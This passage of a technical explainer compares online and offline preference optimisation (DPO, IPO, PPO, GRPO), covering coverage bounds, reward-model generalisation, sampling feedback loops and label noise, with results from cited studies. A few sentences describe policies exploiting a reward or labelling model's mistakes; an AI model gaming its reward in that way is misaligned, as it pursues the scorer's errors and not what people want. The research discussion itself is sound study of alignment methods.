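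Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether it helps to lower the probability of bad answers, which they call a negative gradient. DPO and PPO do this, while SFT on preferred answers does not. On fixed data, DPO clearly beat SFT in the short-answer task and matched it in the 203-token task. It also beat SFT on two general preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

The two benefits add up. In the short-answer task, DPO trained on fresh answers learned faster than both offline DPO and PPO, and reached a better result. All the methods did about equally well in the 203-token task. However, length is unusually easy for a reward model to learn, and Tajwar and colleagues did not study how reward model quality affects the results. They do not claim that online DPO will always beat PPO.

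### What the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap through *coverage*, which measures how well the data represent the answers a trained policy might give. They assume that the reference model wrote the data, and ask for a constant $C$ such that, for every prompt and answer,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

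Global coverage requires this of every possible policy. One possible policy always gives the reference model's rarest answer, so if the reference model gives that answer with a probability of one in a million, $C$ must be at least a million. Local coverage requires it only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Let $\epsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on answers from the reference model. Song and colleagues proved that a policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The bound for DPO uses the global $C$, while the bound for RLHF uses the local $C$, which is never larger and can be much smaller.

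RLHF can rely on local coverage because its KL penalty applies to answers the policy generates. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference model can raise the average reward by at most $2R$. For the best policy, the penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, can't exceed this gain, so the divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward can take any value.

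Song and colleagues' counterexample for DPO has three possible answers, one of which the reference model never gives. If DPO sets the implicit rewards of the other two just 0.01 too low, with $\beta$ at 0.1, both probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third answer. The KL divergence is then infinite, although the reward is almost exactly right on the data. This result is stronger than Xu and colleagues' counterexample, which requires unanimous preferences, but it also depends on a reference probability of exactly zero.

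For real language models, the difference is therefore one of degree. The guarantee for RLHF is also loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, it allows a KL divergence of up to 20. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors can be very large even when the KL is bounded.

### When the best answer is missing

Coverage also affects whether training can find a good answer that is missing from the preference pairs. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the reference model gives each one a third of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The dataset contains many comparisons, all between the answers with rewards of 1 and 2.

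| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 (missing from the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DPO, related answers | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| DPO, unrelated answers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

In the middle row, the network represents the second answer as halfway between the other two. Whatever makes it better than the first then makes the third better still, and DPO finds the ideal policy. In the last row, each answer has its own separate score, so the pairs carry no information about the third answer and its probability falls slightly. (Song and colleagues give a similar example, but print the reward weights in an order that makes the missing answer the worst.)

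In the middle row, the preferred and rejected answers in the data both become less likely. This is a harmless case of likelihood displacement, because the lost probability goes to a better answer.

With fresh sampling, PPO would initially generate the missing answer a third of the time, but that helps only if the reward model scores it correctly. A reward model that gave each answer a separate score would have no more information about the missing answer than DPO does.

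### Fresh answers without labels

Song and colleagues tested a method, HyPO, that uses fresh answers only for the KL penalty. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs, then measures the penalty on new answers from the policy, which nobody labels. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries of Reddit posts:

| Pythia model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL | HyPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
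| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Sampling new answers from the policy helps even without preference labels, because the KL penalty can then be applied to the answers the policy currently generates. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO. HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better to new answers.

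### Online DPO and online IPO

Online DPO and online IPO label the fresh answers too. In the procedure that *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* describes, the current policy generates two answers, $y$ and $y'$, for each prompt in a batch. A preference model compares them and estimates the probability $p$ that $y$ is better. Training then takes one step on the DPO or IPO loss, weighting the two possible orders by $p$ and $1-p$, as in Phoenix-VL 1.5's loss. The updated policy generates the answers for the next batch. The gradient treats the answers as ordinary data, so training does not need to differentiate through the sampling.

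In online IPO, this weighting also fixes a problem with offline IPO, which sets the same target for every pair. If the full target for the gap between the two log-ratios is $c$, the weighted loss is lowest when the gap is $(2p-1)c$. The target is therefore $0.6c$ for a pair with $p = 0.8$ and $0.1c$ for a near tie with $p = 0.55$.

Fresh sampling also changes IPO's objective. Offline IPO trains a policy to beat the answers in the dataset, while online IPO trains it towards the Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the policy, each penalised for moving away from the reference model. At an equilibrium, neither copy can do better by changing alone. Online DPO doesn't generally lead to this equilibrium, but if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, training can settle at the same policy as RLHF.

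These methods are reward-free only in a narrow sense. If people judge every new pair, the policy can be trained directly on their preferences, but this is slow and expensive. If a reward model or preference model labels the pairs instead, developers are again training a separate model and optimising a policy against it. They avoid PPO's value model and policy gradient, but the policy can still exploit the labelling model's mistakes. If a program checks the answers, no learned model is needed to label them, but the result of the check is itself a reward.

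### How much of the gap they close

Online DPO closes much of the gap on chat and maths, where Lanchantin and colleagues found that it performs about as well as GRPO. They also found that semi-online DPO, in which the model that writes the answers is updated less often, came close to fully online training, so the answers don't have to be perfectly fresh. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. However, fresh answers to one kind of prompt did not reliably help with another. Training only on tasks a program can check brought little benefit on open-ended tasks, or even made the model worse at them, and the same was true in reverse. Training on a mix of the two improved performance on both.

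Comparisons with PPO are less consistent. Iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO in Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, but only about a seventh of the gap on CodeContests.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* compared online methods with a simple policy-gradient baseline rather than PPO. The policies had 770 million parameters and summarised news articles, and another language model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries. Online IPO beat the baseline 79% of the time and online DPO beat it 73% of the time.

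These figures probably overstate the advantage of the direct methods. The researchers chose the baseline's settings after 10,000 training steps, but they let the other methods run for up to 30,000 and picked the checkpoints that did best against that baseline. The baseline also learned from a reward model that scores one answer at a time, while the direct methods used a preference model that compares two.

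### Does better sampling help?

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived how the choice of answers affects one step of DPO. If answers don't influence one another, the change in an answer's implicit reward is proportional to

$$(\text{true win rate} - \text{win rate the policy predicts}) \times \text{frequency in the data}$$

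Suppose an answer wins 90% of its comparisons, but the policy's implicit rewards imply a win rate of only 60%. Training raises the answer's implicit reward, and does so ten times as fast if the answer makes up 10% of the data instead of 1%. If the answer never appears in the data, there is no direct signal to raise its reward. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers should include more high-quality answers, and that online DPO does this naturally as the policy improves.

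Their advice seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that answers from a strong policy were of little use for offline training. The theory assumes that training on an answer changes only how likely that answer is, but in a real network it changes many others too. In their own experiments, Kim and colleagues found that training on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely, as predicted, along with others of similar meaning, but training on many pairs at once made many preferred answers less likely. Good answers are probably most useful when the current policy could plausibly have generated them.

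### When sampling reinforces itself

In repeated rounds, the policy's own preferences determine which answers the labeller compares next. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied this mathematically for IPO and found similar behaviour in DPO. They let the reference model follow the latest policy to a degree $\alpha$. The policy after the next round is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\; e^{w_t(y)/\beta}$$

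where $w_t(y)$ is the answer's average win rate against the answers sampled in that round. If $\alpha$ is 0, the reference model never changes. If it is 1, each round starts afresh from the latest policy.

Take two answers that the original model gives equally often, with 80% of people preferring A and $\beta$ at 1. The policy gives A with these probabilities:

| Reference model | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
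|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mostly the latest policy ($\alpha = 0.9$) | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Always the latest policy ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

With a fully updated reference model, even a mild preference eventually removes all variety from the model's answers. When there are more than two possible answers, a higher share of fresh samples can strengthen this effect.

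If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never converge. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. With a fixed reference model and only fresh samples, Chen and colleagues' formula predicts that the policy will keep cycling if $\beta$ is below about 0.17. If half the samples come from a fixed source, the threshold falls to about 0.09. Mixing in samples from a fixed source or raising $\beta$ can therefore stabilise training that would otherwise oscillate.

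The sampling can even change which answer IPO ranks first. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If all three appear equally often, B has an average win rate of 66% and A has 51%, so IPO ranks B first. If nearly all the samples are A, IPO ranks A first. Sampling can't change the order if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but real preferences need not follow it.

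Chen and colleagues tested their predictions by simulation, without training language models. They built sets of preferences among four answers from the ratings in HelpSteer and ran the formula for 3,000 rounds. Larger $\alpha$ and smaller $\beta$ led to more oscillation and collapse, as predicted. Only 118 of about 5,000 sets contained cycles, and some of those probably arose because the researchers chose a quality such as helpfulness at random for each comparison. Developers also run far fewer than 3,000 rounds, so collapse is a more realistic concern than endless cycling.

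### What remains of reinforcement learning's advantage

When DPO also trains on newly generated answers labelled by a similar judge, reinforcement learning does not consistently beat it on chat, summaries or maths. Besides the results above, online DPO beat PPO on both tasks in Spangher and colleagues' benchmark and did about as well as GRPO. Hard programming problems are the main exception, but that evidence comes from iterative DPO with little tuning.

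Reinforcement learning may still make better use of the same answers. If the policy generates eight answers to a prompt, GRPO trains on all eight, while Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO uses only the best and the worst. This could matter when generating answers takes a lot of compute.

No study here compares well-tuned PPO with online and offline DPO under fully matched conditions. Tang and colleagues left out PPO because it has no natural offline version, and Lanchantin and colleagues used GRPO instead. Tajwar and colleagues included PPO, but their direct comparison with online DPO used rewards based on length. Spangher and colleagues tuned PPO and online DPO equally, but they used a 2-billion-parameter model and did not include offline DPO.

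The missing experiment would start from one model and one set of preference pairs, and use those pairs to train a single reward model. It would then compare four runs:

| Run | Answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | Original |
| DPO, relabelled | Fixed | Reward model |
| Online DPO | Fresh | Reward model |
| PPO | Fresh | Reward model |

The difference between the two offline runs would measure the effect of the labeller, and the difference between relabelled and online DPO would measure the effect of fresh answers. Any remaining difference between online DPO and PPO would come from how they learn from those answers. Researchers would need to give both methods the same number of samples and equal tuning, and have an independent judge score the results on difficult code as well as chat. Even then, the two policies would soon write different answers, so researchers would also need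 to train each method on the other's recorded samples, in their original order.

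## Does a separate reward model judge new answers better?

Online DPO usually gets its labels from a reward model, which is often trained on the same preference pairs that offline DPO uses directly. The reward model adds no human judgements, yet policies trained with it tend to be better, most likely because it judges unfamiliar answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does. The difference is only a few percentage points, and when the labels are very unreliable, using a reward model can do more harm than good.

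### Why a second stage should add nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from the data processing inequality, the result in information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but can't create any. Fitting a reward model processes the preference pairs, so the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any either, because no person judges them.

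The usual argument for practice in reinforcement learning is also weak for language models. Practice can teach a robot to recover from its own mistakes, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has written.

Swamy and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Suppose the reward model can express exactly those rewards that are the log-probability of an answer under some policy the network can represent. If direct training on the pairs would find the policy $\hat\pi$, the best-fitting reward is $\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$. Without a reference model, the second stage maximises this reward plus a bonus for varied answers:

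$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

This is highest when $\pi$ equals $\hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training would have found. The equivalence theorem of Rafailov and colleagues assumed an unrestricted choice of policy, whereas this one also covers networks of limited capacity. When there is a reference model, Swamy and colleagues must assume that the network can represent the ideal solution.

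They proved a similar result for SPIN, a method that treats example answers as preferred and the model's own samples as rejected. In its simplest form, SPIN adds one term to the SFT gradient, and with a fixed reference model that term comes down to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

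On average, this form of SPIN therefore makes the same updates as SFT.

Experiments contradict the theory. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. They built the reward model from the same SFT model and preference pairs, adding only one layer. For online DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's favourite and least favourite became the new pair. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

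| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

After equal numbers of training steps, online DPO led by 6 to 7 points. Both methods used the same loss, so the loss can't explain the lead. However, the best and worst of 25 summaries probably differ more in quality than two summaries from the dataset, and Geng and colleagues' work on delta learning suggests that a wider gap can improve results by itself.

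Swamy and colleagues also found evidence against three other explanations: that online methods stay closer to the reference model, that sampling makes the optimisation easier, and that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data than a policy can. They don't claim to have ruled these out completely.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

DPO's implicit reward can rank answers as a reward model does, so researchers can compare the two directly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both on one of three datasets (Anthropic's dialogue data, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback), then measured how often each ranked the preferred answer first on held-out pairs from the same dataset and pairs from five others. The table averages their results over the three training sets, and guessing would score 50%.

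| Starting model | Same dataset, implicit reward | Same dataset, reward model | Other datasets, implicit reward | Other datasets, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

On familiar data, the separate reward model and the DPO model were equally accurate. On unfamiliar data, the reward model was more accurate for every combination of model and training set, by an average of 2.8 percentage points, or about a sixth of the reward model's lead over guessing. It was also more accurate when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the answers, to ones written by Llama 3 models.

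There were exceptions on individual tests. After training on Chatbot Arena, Gemma 2B's implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the reward model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. It also scored higher on RewardBench (60.1% against 56.3%). After training on either of the other two datasets, the reward model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points. Lin and colleagues did not train on code or mathematical reasoning.

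A more accurate judge also led to better policies. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma 2B, using either the reward model or the implicit reward to choose the best and worst of eight new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran three rounds on Pythia 2.8B with Anthropic's dialogue data. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to supply the original labels and judge the final answers.

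| | Lin and colleagues (AlpacaEval 2) | Zhang, Zhou and Cai (average win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 10.1% | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO, implicit reward labels | 11.1% | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO, reward model labels | 13.9% | 72.7% |

The second column averages win rates against the SFT model's answers and against the dataset's preferred answers. In both experiments, only about a third of the gain over offline DPO remained when the labels came from the implicit reward. Much of the benefit of new answers in these runs therefore came from using a better judge to label them.

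These results are compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that ranking accuracy hardly predicts win rates. They measured how well a finished policy ranks pairs of answers, whereas these experiments varied the accuracy of the judge that labels the training data.

### Memorising the labels

One possible reason for the difference is that the implicit reward memorises its training labels more easily. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this by labelling every training pair at random, so that a model could fit the labels only by memorising them. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, for three passes at the same learning rate. The DPO policy learned the random labels almost perfectly, and its loss on correctly labelled held-out pairs rose. The reward model's loss stayed at about the level of guessing on both the training and held-out pairs.

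The result was the same at every $\beta$ they tried. It supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' suggestion that reward models protect RLHF by fitting one-sided labels less closely than DPO does.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai attribute the difference to the output layer, which has about 2,000 weights in the reward model and 103 million in the policy. That can't be the whole explanation, because training also adjusts the other layers, which give the reward model more than enough capacity to memorise. The implicit reward adds up small changes over hundreds of tokens, so it may change faster at the same learning rate. With more passes over the data or a higher learning rate, the reward model might memorise the labels too.

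### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, the *generation-verification gap*. For many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. It is much easier, for example, to check a school timetable for clashes than to draw one up. If the rule behind people's preferences is simple, a modest number of preference pairs may be enough to learn it. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well by that rule. Together, these two steps only have to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search all the policies the network can represent.

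A bound that Zhang, Zhou and Cai prove shows why a smaller choice needs less data. Suppose a method picks the best-fitting of $N$ candidate preference models, one of which is exactly right. With $n$ pairs, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error in its predicted preferences (measured by squared Hellinger distance) is at most

$$\frac{2 \log(N/\delta)}{n}$$

Squaring the number of candidates roughly doubles the number of pairs needed for the same guarantee. A neural network is not a finite list of candidates, so the bound only indicates how the need for data grows.

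The same network can serve as policy or reward model, so it may be unclear why one job should be simpler. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain it through the order in which a policy writes. A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so its choice has to reflect how the answer is likely to continue. If an answer has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, the ideal policy chooses the first with probability

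$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{q(a)/\beta}, \qquad q(a) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid a)}\big[e^{r(a,b)/\beta}\big]$$

The value $q(a)$ combines the reward with the reference model's tendencies, so it can be complicated even when $r$ is simple. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Swamy and colleagues as further evidence that a policy needs a larger network than a reward model does.

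### How a sparse reward saves data

Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which this difference changes the number of pairs needed. Each first token has $d$ features, but its reward is *sparse*, meaning that it depends on only a small number $k$ of them. The second token adds its own reward, and they arranged the features so that the expected value of this second reward depends on all $d$ features of the first token. The reward model therefore has to learn $k$ nonzero weights for the first token, while the DPO policy has to learn $d$.

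With $n$ pairs, the squared error of the learned reward is at most proportional to

$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \;\text{ for the reward model, and at least proportional to }\; \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO.}$$

If $d$ is 1,000 and $k$ is 10, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many pairs, ignoring constants.

The theorem gives both methods the correct weights for the second token, and its best reward estimator searches over every possible set of $k$ features, which is impractical for large $d$. A practical estimator has a weaker guarantee, proportional to $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, or a million pairs in this example. At that size, the practical estimator's guarantee is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO, so the proof shows an advantage only for the impractical estimator.

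Shi and colleagues provide better support with an experiment on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters). They trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, labelled either for general quality or for safety. With both kinds of label, the reward models were more accurate than the DPO policies when pairs were scarce. Shi and colleagues also cite later work by Razin and colleagues, who found DPO worse at learning the reward on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

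### When a network can't represent the truth

More data doesn't help if the network can't represent the right solution. Shi and colleagues worked out which method wins with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Policy network can represent the ideal policy | Policy network can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
| Reward model can't | DPO at least as good | Either can win |

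Their examples use three answers, which the reference model gives equally often. Suppose A and B have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The ideal policy gives A and B half the time each and almost never gives C. But the policy network ties the answers together, so that C's score is always halfway between those of A and B:

$$\pi(A) : \pi(B) : \pi(C) = e^{x/2} : e^{-x/2} : 1, \qquad -4 \le x \le 4$$

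The network can make C unlikely only by favouring A over B or B over A. With the correct reward, the best choice is an extreme value of $x$. At $x = 4$ the policy gives A with probability 0.87, B with 0.02 and C with 0.12. DPO stays at $x = 0$ and gives each answer a third of the time. The pairs of A and B are ties, which favour $x = 0$, while the pairs of A and C pull $x$ up exactly as hard as the pairs of B and C pull it down. New answers don't necessarily help, since online DPO ends at the same point even with PILAF, a sampling method designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective.

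This happens because DPO fits the policy whose implied preferences are closest, on average over the pairs in the data, to people's real ones. If the network can't match them all, the result is a compromise in which common pairs count most. If the pairs of A and C were three times as common as each of the other two kinds, DPO would give A 52% of the time, B 18% and C 30%, although nobody's preferences had changed. A reward model that can represent the true reward would learn the same reward from either dataset. *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2026), concurrent work cited by Shi and colleagues, describes the problem geometrically.

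The second example restricts the reward model instead of the policy. The policy can be any distribution, but the reward model has to score C halfway between A and B. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF returns the reference model unchanged, while DPO finds the ideal policy.

In the third example, both networks have the original restriction, and the rewards for A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0. RLHF and offline DPO reach $x \approx 1.5$ and give A 59% of the time. Ordinary online DPO reaches $x = 4$ and gives A 87% of the time. As its policy gives A more often, it rarely generates B, so there are fewer pairs of B and C to lower $x$. If the two networks have different restrictions, either RLHF or offline DPO can perform better.

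Shi and colleagues reproduced this pattern with GPT-2-large. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was weak and the reward model was perfect, but lost when the reward model was weak.

Shi and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that DPO beat PPO in the 2023 film-review experiment because the reward model was weak. DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true reward, so a weak reward model can't be the main reason.

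### Using the reward model without new answers

Developers can also use a reward model's judgements on the original answers. In DP3O, the method that Zhang, Zhou and Cai propose, a reward model first estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the labelled winner of each pair is better. DPO then uses the same weighted loss as Phoenix-VL 1.5, with a blend of this estimate and the original label as the probability:

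$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. If $\hat p$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then $q$ is 0.8 and the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39.

In the dialogue experiment, DP3O's average win rate was 68.0%, compared with 63.3% for DPO. Since both methods trained on the same fixed answers, the gain must come from better labels. The results were worse when a DPO policy's implicit reward supplied the probabilities instead.

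Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, but in this experiment DP3O scored nearly 5 points lower, although it took 42% less time. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O raised DPO's score from 15.1% to 17.6% on Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% on Llama 3 8B. SimPO, which does not use a reward model, scored higher on comparable models in Meng and colleagues' tests. Zhang, Zhou and Cai did not compare DP3O with length-normalised methods such as SimPO.

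### When the reward model misleads

A separate reward model can also make things worse, because training against it favours whatever answers it overrates. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's experiments with wrong labels show how badly this can go:

| Labels reversed | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

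With 45% of labels reversed, the pairs contain very little information. Offline DPO's answers still beat the SFT model's 52% of the time, but iterative DPO's did so only 17% of the time. In every round of iterative DPO, the reward model picked the best and worst of eight new answers, which tends to select the answers it misjudges most. DP3O used the same kind of reward model but did not search for answers with extreme scores, and it remained slightly better than DPO.

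Average accuracy, which Lin and colleagues measured, can therefore be a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in training. Ivison and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, since a reward model with a better RewardBench score led to a slightly worse policy.

### Signs that a second stage will pay

These results suggest several measurements that a developer could make before running a second stage, although none of the studies tested them as predictors across many tasks.

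The most direct test is to have the current policy write new answers, collect independent judgements of them, and compare how accurately the reward model and DPO's implicit reward predict those judgements. A gap of 3 points is hard to detect with fewer than a couple of thousand pairs. The test should use the prompts planned for the second stage, because the two were equally accurate on familiar data. If those prompts closely resemble the preference data, a separate reward model is less useful.

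Learning curves can indicate whether judging answers is simpler than writing them. The developer trains a reward model and a DPO policy on increasing fractions of the preference pairs. If the reward model's accuracy on new answers levels off early while the DPO policy's implicit reward is still becoming more accurate, the second stage is likely to help. The second stage is also more likely to help if a much smaller reward model does nearly as well as a large one. If accuracy keeps improving with the reward model's size, the reward model may be the weaker of the two networks, in which case Shi and colleagues' analysis favours DPO.

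The generation-verification gap is extreme in programming, since running tests is far easier than writing a program that passes them. This fits Xu and colleagues' coding experiments, where test results replaced the reward model and PPO beat DPO by a large margin.

Label quality limits how well any of this works. In Zhang, Zhou and Cai's experiments, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO with 30% of labels reversed but was far worse with 45%. Developers can estimate label reliability by having several people judge the same pairs. If a reward model trained on the labels ranks held-out pairs little better than chance, using its probabilities as soft labels or collecting better data is safer than optimising a policy against its scores.
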